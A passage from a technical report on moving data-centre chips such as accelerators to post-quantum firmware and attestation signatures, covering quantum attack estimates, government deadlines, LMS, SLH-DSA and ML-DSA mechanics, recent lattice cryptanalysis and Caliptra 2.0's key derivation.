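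Estimates for elliptic curves have fallen faster. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) quotes a 2022 estimate that breaking a 256-bit curve within an hour would take about 317 million physical qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation, estimates that fewer than 500,000 could do it in minutes. One of its two circuits uses at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. If the gates run one after another at 10 microseconds each, the second circuit takes about 12 minutes.

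The lowest detailed estimate comes from Alice & Bob, a company that builds "cat qubits". In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 23,000 cat qubits could break RSA-2048 in just over three days.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Run time | Main hardware assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Surface-code error correction |
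| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Over 3 days | 0.1% error rate per gate |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | 0.1% error rate; superconducting qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% phase-flip rate; no bit flips |
| Same | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 1 hour | Same |

The cat-qubit figures depend on hardware that does not exist. Qubits are subject to two kinds of error, bit flips and phase flips. A cat qubit makes bit flips very rare, so the machine needs to correct only phase flips, which takes far fewer physical qubits. For RSA-2048, the estimate by Pappalardo and colleagues requires a qubit that goes about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If bit flips occur about once an hour, the estimate rises to about 45,000 qubits. They worked out only the RSA machine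 in full and describe the elliptic-curve figures as rough upper bounds.

Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney's million-qubit figure assumes that no qubit is defective. A builder would have to make more qubits than that or find better ways to work around the faulty ones.

Two pieces of evidence support the 256-bit results, although Babbush and colleagues withheld their circuits to avoid helping attackers. They published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets readers confirm that circuits of the stated size exist without seeing them. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an independent group also openly published a construction that needs comparable resources in June 2026.

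Both 256-bit estimates in the table are for secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses, whereas chips generally use P-256 or P-384. P-256 keys are the same length, so attacking them should take similar resources. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) covers P-256 directly and gives a computer-checked theorem on the attack's resources and probability of success.

P-384 keys are 1.5 times as long as 256-bit keys. If the number of logical qubits grows approximately in proportion to key length and the number of gates with its cube, breaking P-384 would take very roughly 1,800 to 2,200 logical qubits and 240 to 300 million Toffoli gates, or 40 to 50 minutes at 10 microseconds per gate. A larger curve therefore gives a chip little extra time. *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (NSA, 2024) states that larger RSA or elliptic-curve keys do not address the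 threat.

A quantum computer's speed matters less for attacks on chips than for attacks on cryptocurrencies. A thief intercepting a Bitcoin payment has only minutes to break the key, so Babbush and colleagues distinguish fast machines, such as superconducting ones, from slow machines that use atoms or ions. A chipmaker's root key may stay in use for 26 years, as in the earlier example, so breaking it would be worthwhile even if it took several months. Chipmakers therefore have to take slow machines, including a Caltech design that could run Shor's algorithm with as few as 10,000 atomic qubits, as seriously as fast ones.

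### Current hardware and expert forecasts

The largest machines that *Quantum Horizon* lists have between 1,100 and 1,200 physical qubits. The attack by Babbush and colleagues would need about 400 times as many, and an attack using a cat-qubit machine would need about 20 times as many. Mothukuri and Parizi report that researchers have also trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array and kept them in a usable state for 12.6 seconds, though the array is not yet a computer.

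Today's logical qubits are not reliable enough for the attack, so counting them understates the gap. A group from Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra has demonstrated up to 96, while the attack needs 1,200 that can survive tens of millions of Toffoli gates. The most encouraging result for builders is probably Google's Willow chip of December 2024, which has only 105 qubits. Its errors became rarer as Google used more physical qubits for each logical one, which large-scale error correction depends on.

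Several companies plan to have 100,000 or more physical qubits by the early 2030s. Mothukuri and Parizi assume 250 to 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, which would give a 100,000-qubit machine only 100 to 400 logical qubits. The cat-qubit design needs about 16 per logical qubit for RSA-2048, so 100,000 would be more than enough to break it. How soon the attack becomes possible therefore depends at least as much on progress in error correction as on the number of qubits.

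In a 2024 Global Risk Institute survey, 47 experts put the chance of such a machine arriving by 2034 at 34%, twice the figure in the institute's 2022 survey. All but the first of the estimates in the table came after the 2024 survey, so the same experts would probably give a higher figure now. But Mothukuri and Parizi note that the field has had repeated delays over two decades and that wiring, cooling and control electronics could cause more.

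Governments do not claim to know when a quantum computer will be able to forge signatures. The White House budget office memorandum *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) says such a machine may appear in the coming decade. NSA says only that expert assessments disagree significantly.

The public may also get little warning. Babbush and colleagues argue that researchers should stop publishing the details of better attacks, and a government with a working machine would have good reason to keep it secret. If a maker plans to act only when the first forged signature appears, its root key could already have been unsafe for years.

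### Factoring records on ordinary GPUs

RSA keys are also becoming easier to break with conventional computers. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had been 829 bits since 2020, and it was broken twice in September 2026. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's coding agent Devin, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to GPUs and ran it on idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with data-centre GPU fleets could now break 1024-bit keys.

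The number field sieve is the best conventional method for factoring RSA keys. By its standard formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit key, and a 2048-bit key takes tens of billions of times as much as the 896-bit key. Conventional computers therefore do not threaten RSA-2048 unless someone finds a much better method. The sieve does not work against elliptic curves, for which the best known conventional attack takes exponential time. The immediate danger is to old devices whose ROM accepts firmware signed with a 1024-bit RSA key. An attacker does not need a quantum computer to forge those signatures, so the devices' owners already face the problem that owners of ECDSA-only chips will face later.

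### Official deadlines

The US government's dates differ by type of system, and several differ for encryption and signatures. The table gives the dates that affect signatures.

| Policy | Who has to follow it | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NSA's CNSA 2.0, general dates | Owners of national security systems | New purchases comply from 1 January 2027; equipment that cannot comply goes by the end of 2030; use is mandatory by the end of 2031 |
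| NSA's CNSA 2.0, firmware signing | Same | Post-quantum signatures only by 2030 |
| Executive Order 14412 | Civilian agencies, for high-value and high-impact systems | End of 2031; encryption keys a year earlier |
| Procurement rule under the same order, not yet in force | Covered federal contractors | End of 2030 |
| White House budget office memorandum | Civilian agencies, for their remaining systems | 2035 |
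| Department of War strategy | All the department's systems | Support by the end of 2030, use by the end of 2031, with exceptions |
| NIST IR 8547, draft | Users of NIST's standards | RSA and elliptic curves deprecated after 2030 and disallowed after 2035 |

CNSA 2.0 is NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, which include most military and intelligence systems. It accepts ML-DSA-87 for any signature, and the hash-based schemes LMS and XMSS for firmware. NSA treats firmware as the most urgent case because its signature scheme is often fixed for the life of the system. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) quotes the agency's timetable, which was to prefer the new signatures by 2025 and use only those by 2030.

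These dates have exceptions. NSA can set separate schedules for particular products, and system owners can apply for waivers. *US Federal PQC Mandate After June 2026*, a consultant's guide, gives 2033 as the final date for cloud services, operating systems and some constrained devices. An accelerator in a military cloud might therefore have until 2033 for some functions, but its firmware signatures would still have to meet the 2030 deadline.

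The main document for civilian agencies is Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed on 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). It excludes national security systems and covers only high-value assets and systems where a security failure would have a high impact. It also orders regulators to propose a rule by about 19 December 2026 that would require covered contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. According to the guide, contractors are expected to pass the requirement down to their suppliers, which could include chipmakers that never sell to the government directly.

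The technical appendix to Vought's memorandum requires agencies to move device attestation, which is often rooted in a TPM, to post-quantum algorithms to prevent spoofing. Agencies must also identify systems that cannot support the new algorithms and prioritize replacing them. An agency with ECDSA-only GPUs could therefore have to retire them early, even if no quantum computer could yet forge ECDSA signatures.

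NIST's often-cited timetable comes from *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), an initial public draft published in November 2024. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed it as a draft in August 2026. However, makers would be unwise to expect a later date in the final version, because the White House told agencies in its memorandum to align their plans with the timetable, and NIST says it will remove the vulnerable algorithms from its standards by 2035.

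Other governments have chosen similar dates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in March 2025 to finish planning by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and complete the work by 2035. The European Union's roadmap of June 2025 sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for high-risk uses and 2035 for as many others as feasible. Microsoft said in August 2025 that it aimed to finish moving its products and services by 2033.

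None of the US dates binds a private company that rents GPUs to other private companies, but a cloud company that serves both government and private customers may prefer to buy a single kind of chip. Makers also have to allow time for official validation of their cryptography, which takes around 18 months or more according to the guide. A maker that wants a validated chip on sale in January 2028 would have had to submit it by about mid-2026.

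### Mosca's inequality for an accelerator

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for whether a migration will finish in time. There is a problem if

- x + y > z

where x is the number of years for which the old cryptography must remain secure after the migration, y is the number of years the migration takes, and z is the number of years until an attack is possible. For encrypted data, x is how long the data must stay secret. For a chip that cannot change its keys, x is how long the last vulnerable chip stays in use after its sale, and y is the time until that sale.

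Suppose the maker of an accelerator with an ECDSA-only ROM freezes the design at the end of 2026, sells the chip from 2028 to 2030, and expects customers to retire the last one by the end of 2040. Then y = 4 and x = 10, so ECDSA has to stay secure for 14 years. If an attack becomes possible at the end of 2034, z = 8 and the last chips will be exposed for 14 − 8 = 6 years. The experts surveyed in 2024 gave a roughly one-in-three chance of an attack by that date.

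The next table varies the assumptions. All dates are year-end, and the last three columns show how many years the last chips are exposed.

| Case | y | x | ECDSA needed until | Attack in 2031 | Attack in 2034 | Attack in 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main example | 4 | 10 | 2040 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Three years of use | 4 | 3 | 2033 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Six years of use | 4 | 6 | 2036 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
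| Fourteen years of use, with a second owner | 4 | 14 | 2044 | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| Sales continue until 2032 | 6 | 10 | 2042 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Post-quantum code in ROM; all chips switched by 2033 | 7 | 0 | 2033 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Evidence on service life, such as Google's long use of the P100, gives a maker little reason to be sure that customers will scrap a chip after three years. If it were sure, it could reasonably leave out post-quantum code. The maker can revoke an old chip's certificate, but it cannot stop someone from using the chip.

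Switching chips in the field to post-quantum signatures gives the same result as scrapping them after three years, but customers keep their hardware. This works only if the ROM contains a post-quantum algorithm from the start and both the chips and the verifiers stop accepting signatures that use ECDSA alone.

The inequality treats z as known, although it is the least certain of the three numbers. Official deadlines are firmer limits. Under NSA's general dates, the chip in the main example could not go into new national security systems at any point in its three years on sale. Civilian agencies would have to stop relying on its signatures in their most important systems at the end of 2031, when the newest chips would be barely a year old. NIST's draft would disallow ECDSA after 2035, five years before the last chips retire. A maker could therefore lose government customers with this design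 even if it expects no quantum attack before 2040.

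## Choosing a signature algorithm that a chip must keep for life

A chip can check firmware only with the signature algorithms in its ROM, so a chip designed in 2026 needs at least one that will probably remain secure into the 2040s. NIST has approved four post-quantum candidates. LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA depend only on hash functions, whereas ML-DSA depends on a newer kind of mathematical problem involving lattices.

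### LMS: one-time signatures in a tree

Suppose a signer wants to sign a digit between 0 and 15. They pick a secret random value x, hash it 15 times in a row and publish the result, H¹⁵(x). To sign the digit 9, they reveal H⁹(x). A verifier hashes this value six more times and checks that the result matches the published value. Nobody can turn H⁹(x) into a signature on 8, because that would mean running the hash function backwards.

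Anyone can turn a signature on the digit 9 into a signature on 10 by hashing it once more. LMS (Leighton–Micali signatures) prevents this with a checksum. The signer adds up 15 − d for every digit d in the message's hash and signs the total in the same way. Raising a digit lowers the total, so a forger would have to reverse the hash for at least one of the checksum's digits.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification allows one set of LMS parameters, which uses 24-byte hashes. Each hash is split into 48 four-bit digits. The checksum can be as high as 48 × 15 = 720, which takes three more digits, so each one-time signature uses 51 chains, one per digit. The signature is 1,252 bytes long, made up of 51 × 24 = 1,224 bytes of chain values, a 24-byte random value that the signer hashes with the message, and a 4-byte type code.

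Each set of chains can safely sign only one message, so LMS joins many one-time keys in a Merkle tree. The signer generates 2¹⁵ = 32,768 one-time keys and hashes the public half of each to make the leaves. The signer then hashes the leaves in pairs and repeats this with the results, for 15 levels in total, until only the root is left. The public key is this 24-byte root with a 16-byte identifier and two type codes, 48 bytes in total.

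A signature has to show that its one-time key belongs to the tree, so it includes the neighbouring hash at each of the 15 levels (15 × 24 = 360 bytes). The verifier combines these hashes with the leaf and should arrive at the root. The full signature is:

- 4 (leaf number) + 1,252 (one-time signature) + 4 (tree type) + 360 (path) = 1,620 bytes

Checking a signature takes about 400 hash computations, mostly along the hash chains. Generating the key takes about 25 million (32,768 × 51 × 15), but the maker does this only once.

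XMSS uses the same two components but mixes an extra pseudorandom value into each step. This allows a security proof with weaker assumptions about the hash function, but requires several times as much hashing.

### Keeping track of used keys

If the signer uses one leaf for two messages, and a chain reveals position 9 for one message and position 4 for the other, an attacker can produce every position from 4 upwards. The same happens on the other 50 chains, including the checksum's, so the attacker can sign any message whose digit on each chain is at or above the lower of the two positions revealed there. With Caliptra's parameters, finding such a message takes very roughly 100 billion tries. The attacker can keep the same firmware and change only the random value in the signature on each try, and a modern GPU could finish the search within minutes.

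This mistake is easy to make in ordinary computing. Restoring a signing server from last week's backup, or running two servers with copies of one key, would make the leaf counter repeat values.

NIST's Special Publication 800-208, the US standard for LMS and XMSS, therefore restricts how the signer handles the private key. A hardware module with validated physical protection must generate the keys and sign with them, and it must never export the private key. It must also record a leaf as used before it releases the signature. If the power fails in between, the signer loses a leaf but doesn't reuse one. NIST considers these schemes unsuitable for general use and recommends them mainly for cases like firmware, where a device has a long life and cannot easily change algorithms later.

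A maker may need its firmware-signing key for 16 years, but the ban on exporting keys means that a key held in only one module is lost if that module breaks. NIST suggests dividing the signing among several modules in advance, each with its own tree. Caliptra's format doesn't support a tree that certifies other trees, but its key list can hold up to 32 LMS keys. A maker could generate these keys in modules at different sites and switch to another key if a module fails. Together, the 32 keys could make 1,048,576 signatures (32,768 each).

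A single key is enough for releases, since a new version every month for 16 years needs only 192 signatures. But a company that signed ten test builds a day would use up the key's signatures in nine years, so it should sign test builds with a separate key that production chips don't accept.

### SLH-DSA: hash-based signatures without a counter

An SLH-DSA signer doesn't need to record which keys it has used. Each SLH-DSA key contains so many "few-time" keys, 2⁶⁴ in the 256s version, that the signer can pick one pseudorandomly for each signature. A few-time key remains secure if the signer happens to pick it more than once. NIST's design target is up to 2⁶⁴ signatures per SLH-DSA key.

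Nobody could build a tree of that size, so SLH-DSA stacks eight layers of small trees, each with 256 leaves, and the signer computes only the trees on the path to the chosen leaf. Each tree signs the root of the tree below it. A signature is 29,792 bytes long and contains a one-time signature from each layer and the few-time signature at the bottom. Signing takes about 3 million hash computations. Checking a signature takes about 4,500, around ten times as many as checking an LMS signature.

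### ML-DSA: commitment, challenge, response and rejection

ML-DSA's public key is based on a system of equations with small errors:

- t = A·s₁ + s₂ (mod q)

Here q is 8,380,417, A is a public table of numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are secret lists of small numbers, which lie between −2 and 2 in ML-DSA-87. Without s₂, anyone could find s₁ with school algebra. The small errors that s₂ adds make this extremely hard, as far as anyone knows. Cryptographers call this the learning-with-errors problem, and solving it amounts to finding the point in a high-dimensional grid, or lattice, that lies unusually close to a given target.

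The numbers in A follow a pattern, so ML-DSA-87 can specify about 3.7 million of them with only 14,336, arranged as 8 × 7 polynomials with 256 coefficients each. This pattern makes the scheme practical, but attackers may be able to exploit it. Lattices with this pattern are called module lattices.

To sign a message, the chip goes through four steps:

1. **Commitment.** It picks a random list y, with numbers up to about 524,000 in size, computes w = A·y and keeps the high-order part of w.
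2. **Challenge.** It hashes the message together with that high-order part. The hash determines c, a polynomial with 60 coefficients equal to 1 or −1 and the rest equal to 0.
3. **Response.** It computes z = y + c·s₁.
4. **Rejection.** If a number in z is too close to the limit for y, or the low-order part of w − c·s₂ is too large, it discards everything and starts again with a new y.

The signature consists mainly of c and z. A verifier computes A·z − c·t, which works out as follows:

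- A·(y + c·s₁) − c·(A·s₁ + s₂) = A·y − c·s₂ = w − c·s₂

No number in c·s₂ exceeds 60 × 2 = 120, so subtracting c·s₂ from w leaves the high-order part of w unchanged in the attempts that the chip keeps. The verifier hashes this part with the message and checks that the result matches the challenge. It also checks that the numbers in z are small, because otherwise a forger could solve the equations directly.

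The rejection step protects the private key. The secret c·s₁ shifts each number in y by at most 120. If z contained a number 100 above the maximum for y, an attacker would know that the shift was at least 100. Many such clues would reveal s₁, so the chip keeps z only if every possible secret was equally likely to produce it. For ML-DSA-87, about 66% of attempts pass this test on z and 39% pass the other test, so about 26% pass both and the chip needs 3.85 attempts on average. About one signature in 20 takes more than ten attempts, and designers have to allow for these slow cases in any time limit on attestation.

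Reusing y for two messages would also expose the key, because subtracting one z from the other leaves (c − c′)·s₁. ML-DSA computes y from the private key and the message, normally with fresh randomness added, so a faulty random-number generator alone doesn't cause a repeat.

### Sizes and speeds

The most useful recent timings come from wolfSSL, which sells a secure bootloader. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on the NXP i.MX95 Cortex-M7* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) reports a boot test on a small processor running at 800 MHz. Checking the signature and booting took 5.25 milliseconds with ML-DSA-87 and 2.18 milliseconds with ECDSA on the P-256 curve. The gap would be narrower with P-384, which Caliptra uses, because P-384 is slower than P-256.

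wolfSSL did not time the hash-based schemes, but it measured SHA-256 on the same processor at 29.2 MiB per second, or about 2 microseconds per 64-byte block. The times for hash-based schemes in the table are estimates from that speed and the number of blocks each scheme has to process.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Time to check | Time to sign | Security depends on | Signatures per key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
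| ECDSA P-384 | 96 bytes | 96 bytes | More than P-256's 2.1 ms | More than P-256's 1.1 ms | Elliptic-curve logarithms, which a quantum computer could find | No practical limit |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | About 5.2 ms | Varies; 3.85 attempts on average | Module-lattice problems | No practical limit |
| LMS, Caliptra's parameters | 48 bytes | 1,620 bytes | About 1 ms | About 1 ms with a stored tree | Hash function | 32,768 |
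| XMSS, height 10 | 64 bytes | 2,500 bytes | About 8 ms | About 8 ms with a stored tree | Hash function | 1,024 |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 bytes | 29,792 bytes | About 10 ms | About 7 seconds | Hash function | 2⁶⁴ |

*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) gives a size of 2,500 to 12,000 bytes for both LMS and XMSS signatures. Caliptra's signatures are smaller because they use short hashes. The paper also cites a comparison of NIST's post-quantum standards in which hash-based schemes were the fastest to verify. That result fits the LMS estimate but not the SLH-DSA estimate. SLH-DSA's speed depends heavily on the version and on whether the chip has a hash circuit.

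Post-quantum code doesn't have to take up more ROM. wolfSSL's bootloader was 940 bytes smaller with ML-DSA-87 than with P-256, because checking an ML-DSA signature doesn't require arithmetic on very large numbers. ML-DSA's larger signatures and keys take up space in the firmware image, where space is plentiful.

### Checking firmware and signing attestations

A chip verifies only one or two firmware signatures at each boot, and the maker signs only when it has a new version, so LMS suits this use very well. D'Onghia and Lioy point out that the maker keeps the record of used keys, so it adds no complexity to the device. They prefer hash-based schemes for secure boot because cryptographers have studied hash functions for longer than lattices.

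LMS is a poor choice for attestation, where the chip itself signs, possibly thousands of times. A chip that attested once a minute would use up 32,768 signatures in less than 23 days. It would have to keep its leaf counter in rewritable memory, and a dishonest operator with access to that memory could restore an old copy and make the chip reuse a leaf. Under DICE, the chip also recomputes its keys at each boot, which for LMS would take almost a minute on wolfSSL's test processor, whereas Caliptra boots in under 200 milliseconds.

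SLH-DSA needs no counter, but it is slow to sign. A close parallel is a web-style connection in which a server proves its identity by signing. Delgado (2026) tested such connections on a single computer in *Signature Placement in Post-Quantum TLS Certificate Hierarchies*. When the server's key used SLH-DSA, connection time and the server's workload rose by orders of magnitude. Performance stayed in a plausible range when the server's key used ML-DSA and SLH-DSA was used only in the certificates above it.

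A chip maker could make the same division. Its root signs only a few certificates over a very long life, so a cautious scheme makes sense even if signing is slow. SLH-DSA would add about 25 kilobytes to each certificate the root signs, compared with ML-DSA-87. A chain of five certificates already has about 36 kilobytes of keys and signatures with ML-DSA-87, compared with less than 1 kilobyte with P-384. LMS is less convenient for a CA that certifies individual chips, because one key with Caliptra's parameters could certify only 32,768 of them.

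ML-DSA is the practical choice for the chip's own signature. The main alternative is FN-DSA, another lattice scheme that NIST has selected, with signatures of 666 to 1,280 bytes. D'Onghia and Lioy cite tests in which it was the most efficient option for attestation. But it relies on precise floating-point arithmetic, which many small security processors lack, and NIST had still not published its standard in January 2026.

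A chip that needs ML-DSA for attestation could also use it to check firmware, which spares the maker the record-keeping that LMS requires. The argument for LMS is that every later repair depends on the firmware check. If someone breaks ML-DSA in 2035, a chip that checks firmware with LMS can still safely install new code with a replacement algorithm, although a CA would have to certify the new key. If the chip checks firmware with ML-DSA alone, an attacker can forge a signature and install their own firmware.

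ML-DSA is known to be vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which recover a key from a chip's timing or power use. This matters only for attestation, where the chip signs with a secret key, because checking a signature involves no secrets.

### Recent attacks on lattice schemes

In the past 14 months, researchers have found better attacks on lattice problems, some of them with AI, but none threatens ML-DSA in practice. Bernstein (2025), a cryptographer who often criticises NIST's choices, pointed in October to an improvement that removes a few bits of security in experiments and perhaps 10 at real key sizes. Losing 10 bits means an attack takes about 1,000 times less computation. ML-DSA-87 is meant to be about as hard to break as a 256-bit cipher, so it could lose 10 bits several times and still be impractical to break.

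In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, broke a small version of HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. HAWK had been attractive for its speed and its 555-byte signatures. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), the model found a previously unnoticed symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Its attack recovered a private key for HAWK-256, a version meant as a challenge for attackers, in 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of slides, reports that HAWK's candidacy ended on 29 July.

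The attack on HAWK shows that a scheme can spend three years in NIST's selection process and then fail because of an overlooked pattern. A maker that had chosen HAWK for its small signatures and put it into ROM could not remove it. The attack does not carry over to ML-DSA, which depends on a different mathematical problem.

The result closest to ML-DSA came at the end of November, when Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some module-lattice problems. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows far more slowly with key size than the exponential time of earlier attacks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than the older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible.

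An attack whose step count grows more slowly with key size can still take more steps at the key sizes used in practice. In an invented example with key size n, an older attack takes 2^(n/10) steps and a newer one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 1,000, the older attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and the newer one about 2⁹⁹⁰. The newer attack is faster only for much larger keys. At n = 100,000, it takes about 2⁴⁵⁸⁰ steps, while the older one takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

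CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will reach practical key sizes. It still advises organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic has become "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the standards over the long run. That doubt is manageable for an owner who can update software, but for a chip with ML-DSA in ROM and 14 years of service ahead, it is a reason to choose ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, and to avoid relying on ML-DSA alone.

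### AI discoveries about older algorithms

On 2 December 2026, NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the algorithms and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found the weaknesses, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. They won't publish their methods, and they plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

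Cryptographers disagree about which algorithms are affected. NSA's advisory asks organisations to look for uses of elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but still allows P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA for roots. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from this that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than expected. He thinks the attack uses conventional computers, since the agencies reported no leap in quantum hardware. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because NSA already required P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA and could have published the same list without any new attack.

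Hurst's objection is sound, and the public evidence can't settle the question. But a maker that avoids P-256 in a new ROM loses only a few milliseconds per boot, while one that keeps it might ship chips whose signatures a conventional computer can forge.

### One signature or two

Germany's and France's cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, recommend pairing a lattice scheme with a classical one during the transition, because lattice schemes are relatively new. Both accept hash-based signatures without a classical one. NSA trusts ML-DSA, a lattice scheme, and does not require a second algorithm for security. It objects that pairing makes systems more complex and would require organisations to migrate again later to remove the classical algorithm.

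NSA has since relaxed its position on encryption, but not on signatures. Valsorda notes that its December advisory permits a widely available key exchange that combines an elliptic curve with a lattice scheme, contrary to its earlier recommendations. He takes this as a sign that NSA had opposed such combinations for simplicity.

A chip that accepts either signature in a pair is open to a downgrade attack, so the agencies disagree only about pairs in which both must verify. The table shows how each rule affects a chip that checks firmware with ML-DSA, ECDSA or both.

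| What goes wrong | ML-DSA alone | Both must verify | Either may verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quantum computer breaks ECDSA | Safe | Safe | Attacker can forge |
| A conventional attack breaks ML-DSA | Attacker can forge | Safe until ECDSA falls too | Attacker can forge |
| A quantum attack breaks ML-DSA | Attacker can forge | Attacker can forge | Attacker can forge |
| The maker loses its ML-DSA key | No more updates | No more updates | Updates continue |

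The only advantage of accepting either signature is that updates can continue after a key is lost, and spare ML-DSA keys allow this more safely.

Bugs are probably a better reason to use two signatures than the risk of a mathematical breakthrough. Bernstein (2026) estimates that, even years after the first quantum attack, attackers will be able to break far fewer keys protected by both an elliptic curve and a post-quantum scheme than keys protected by ML-DSA alone. He argues that new software has many flaws. His cr.yp.to blog (2026) gives the example of ML-KEM, the lattice standard for key exchange. Its reference software has needed three rounds of emergency patches for timing leaks, and most other ML-KEM libraries have had to patch one of those leaks.

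Bernstein's case is stronger for chips than for ordinary software, because a flaw that makes the ROM accept invalid signatures can't be patched as it could be in a library. Timing leaks, however, don't endanger a firmware check. NSA's objection to a second migration is also weaker here, because old ECDSA code in the ROM does no harm if the chip always requires ML-DSA as well. But Bernstein's comparison of key counts is less relevant, because one firmware-signing key can cover a whole product line, and an attacker with a quantum computer would find its ECDSA half worth the time to break.

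Two signatures help less in attestation. Many chips would compute both private keys from one seed, so a thief who extracts the seed gets both. The chip maker also can't force customers to check both signatures. A verifier that has never been updated will check only the ECDSA signature, which gives the customer no protection against a forger with a quantum computer.

Pairing ML-DSA with ECDSA does not protect against every failure of ML-DSA. Anthropic's lattice algorithm needs a large quantum computer, and anyone who had one could break ECDSA with Shor's algorithm first. CIRG advises combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and for this risk the second scheme must also be post-quantum. Pairing ML-DSA with LMS for firmware would add 1,620 bytes to each image and about a millisecond to each boot. Caliptra instead pairs ECDSA with either ML-DSA or LMS, so a maker more worried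 about quantum attacks on lattices than about keeping track of one-time keys should choose LMS.

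## How Caliptra 2.0 uses ML-DSA

Caliptra 2.0 gives a chip an ML-DSA-87 key alongside each ECDSA key in its identity, and its ROM accepts firmware only if it has both an ECDSA signature and a post-quantum one. The circuits, ROM code and specifications are public, so outsiders can work out what a maker could still do if a key leaked or an algorithm failed years after the chips were sold. The documents contradict each other in places, including on whether anyone can still burn some of the fuses that a repair would need.

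### From version 1.0 to version 2.1

Engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to the 2.0 specification, which OCP published in July 2025, 16 months after version 1.0. They gave priority to processors, network cards, accelerators and other data-centre chips that handle customers' unencrypted data. Version 2.0 also covers smaller parts, down to memory modules and power supplies. OCP intends manufacturers to use the open code and circuits unmodified. Chips from different companies should then behave alike, but they would also share any flaw in the ROM.

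Caliptra 1.x let a maker require an LMS signature on firmware in addition to the ECDSA one, but it used only ECDSA for device identity, so the chip had no post-quantum way to prove what it was. Version 2.0 adds ML-DSA for both device identity and firmware signing, and keeps LMS as an alternative for firmware. Version 2.1 adds ML-KEM for key exchange.

Version 2.0 has two operating modes, and the chip maker's choice between them affects how much of the chip ML-DSA signatures protect. In passive mode, which 1.x also had, the maker's boot code controls start-up. Caliptra checks the signatures on its own firmware but only records measurements of the rest, so the maker's boot code might still accept the accelerator's main firmware with an ECDSA signature alone. In subsystem mode, Caliptra authorises the firmware for the whole chip, while a second small processor, the manufacturer control unit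 (MCU), runs the maker's start-up code. A buyer who knows only that an accelerator contains Caliptra 2.0 therefore can't tell whether post-quantum signatures protect its main firmware.

### One seed, two device keys

The ROM specification for version 2.1, from CHIPS Alliance, gives the derivation step by step. At a cold boot, dedicated hardware decrypts the 512-bit device seed and puts it in a key vault, a set of memory slots that the cryptographic circuits can use but software cannot read. The ROM derives an intermediate secret from the seed, erases the seed from the vault, and derives both device keys from the intermediate secret:

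- CDI = KDF(seed, "idevid_cdi")
- ECDSA key = KeyGen_P-384(KDF(CDI, "idevid_ecc_key"))
- ML-DSA key = KeyGen_ML-DSA-87(KDF(CDI, "idevid_mldsa_key"))

The KDF uses HMAC, a keyed hash, with SHA-512, so breaking the ECDSA key does not reveal the ML-DSA key. However, anyone who obtains the seed or the CDI can derive both keys.

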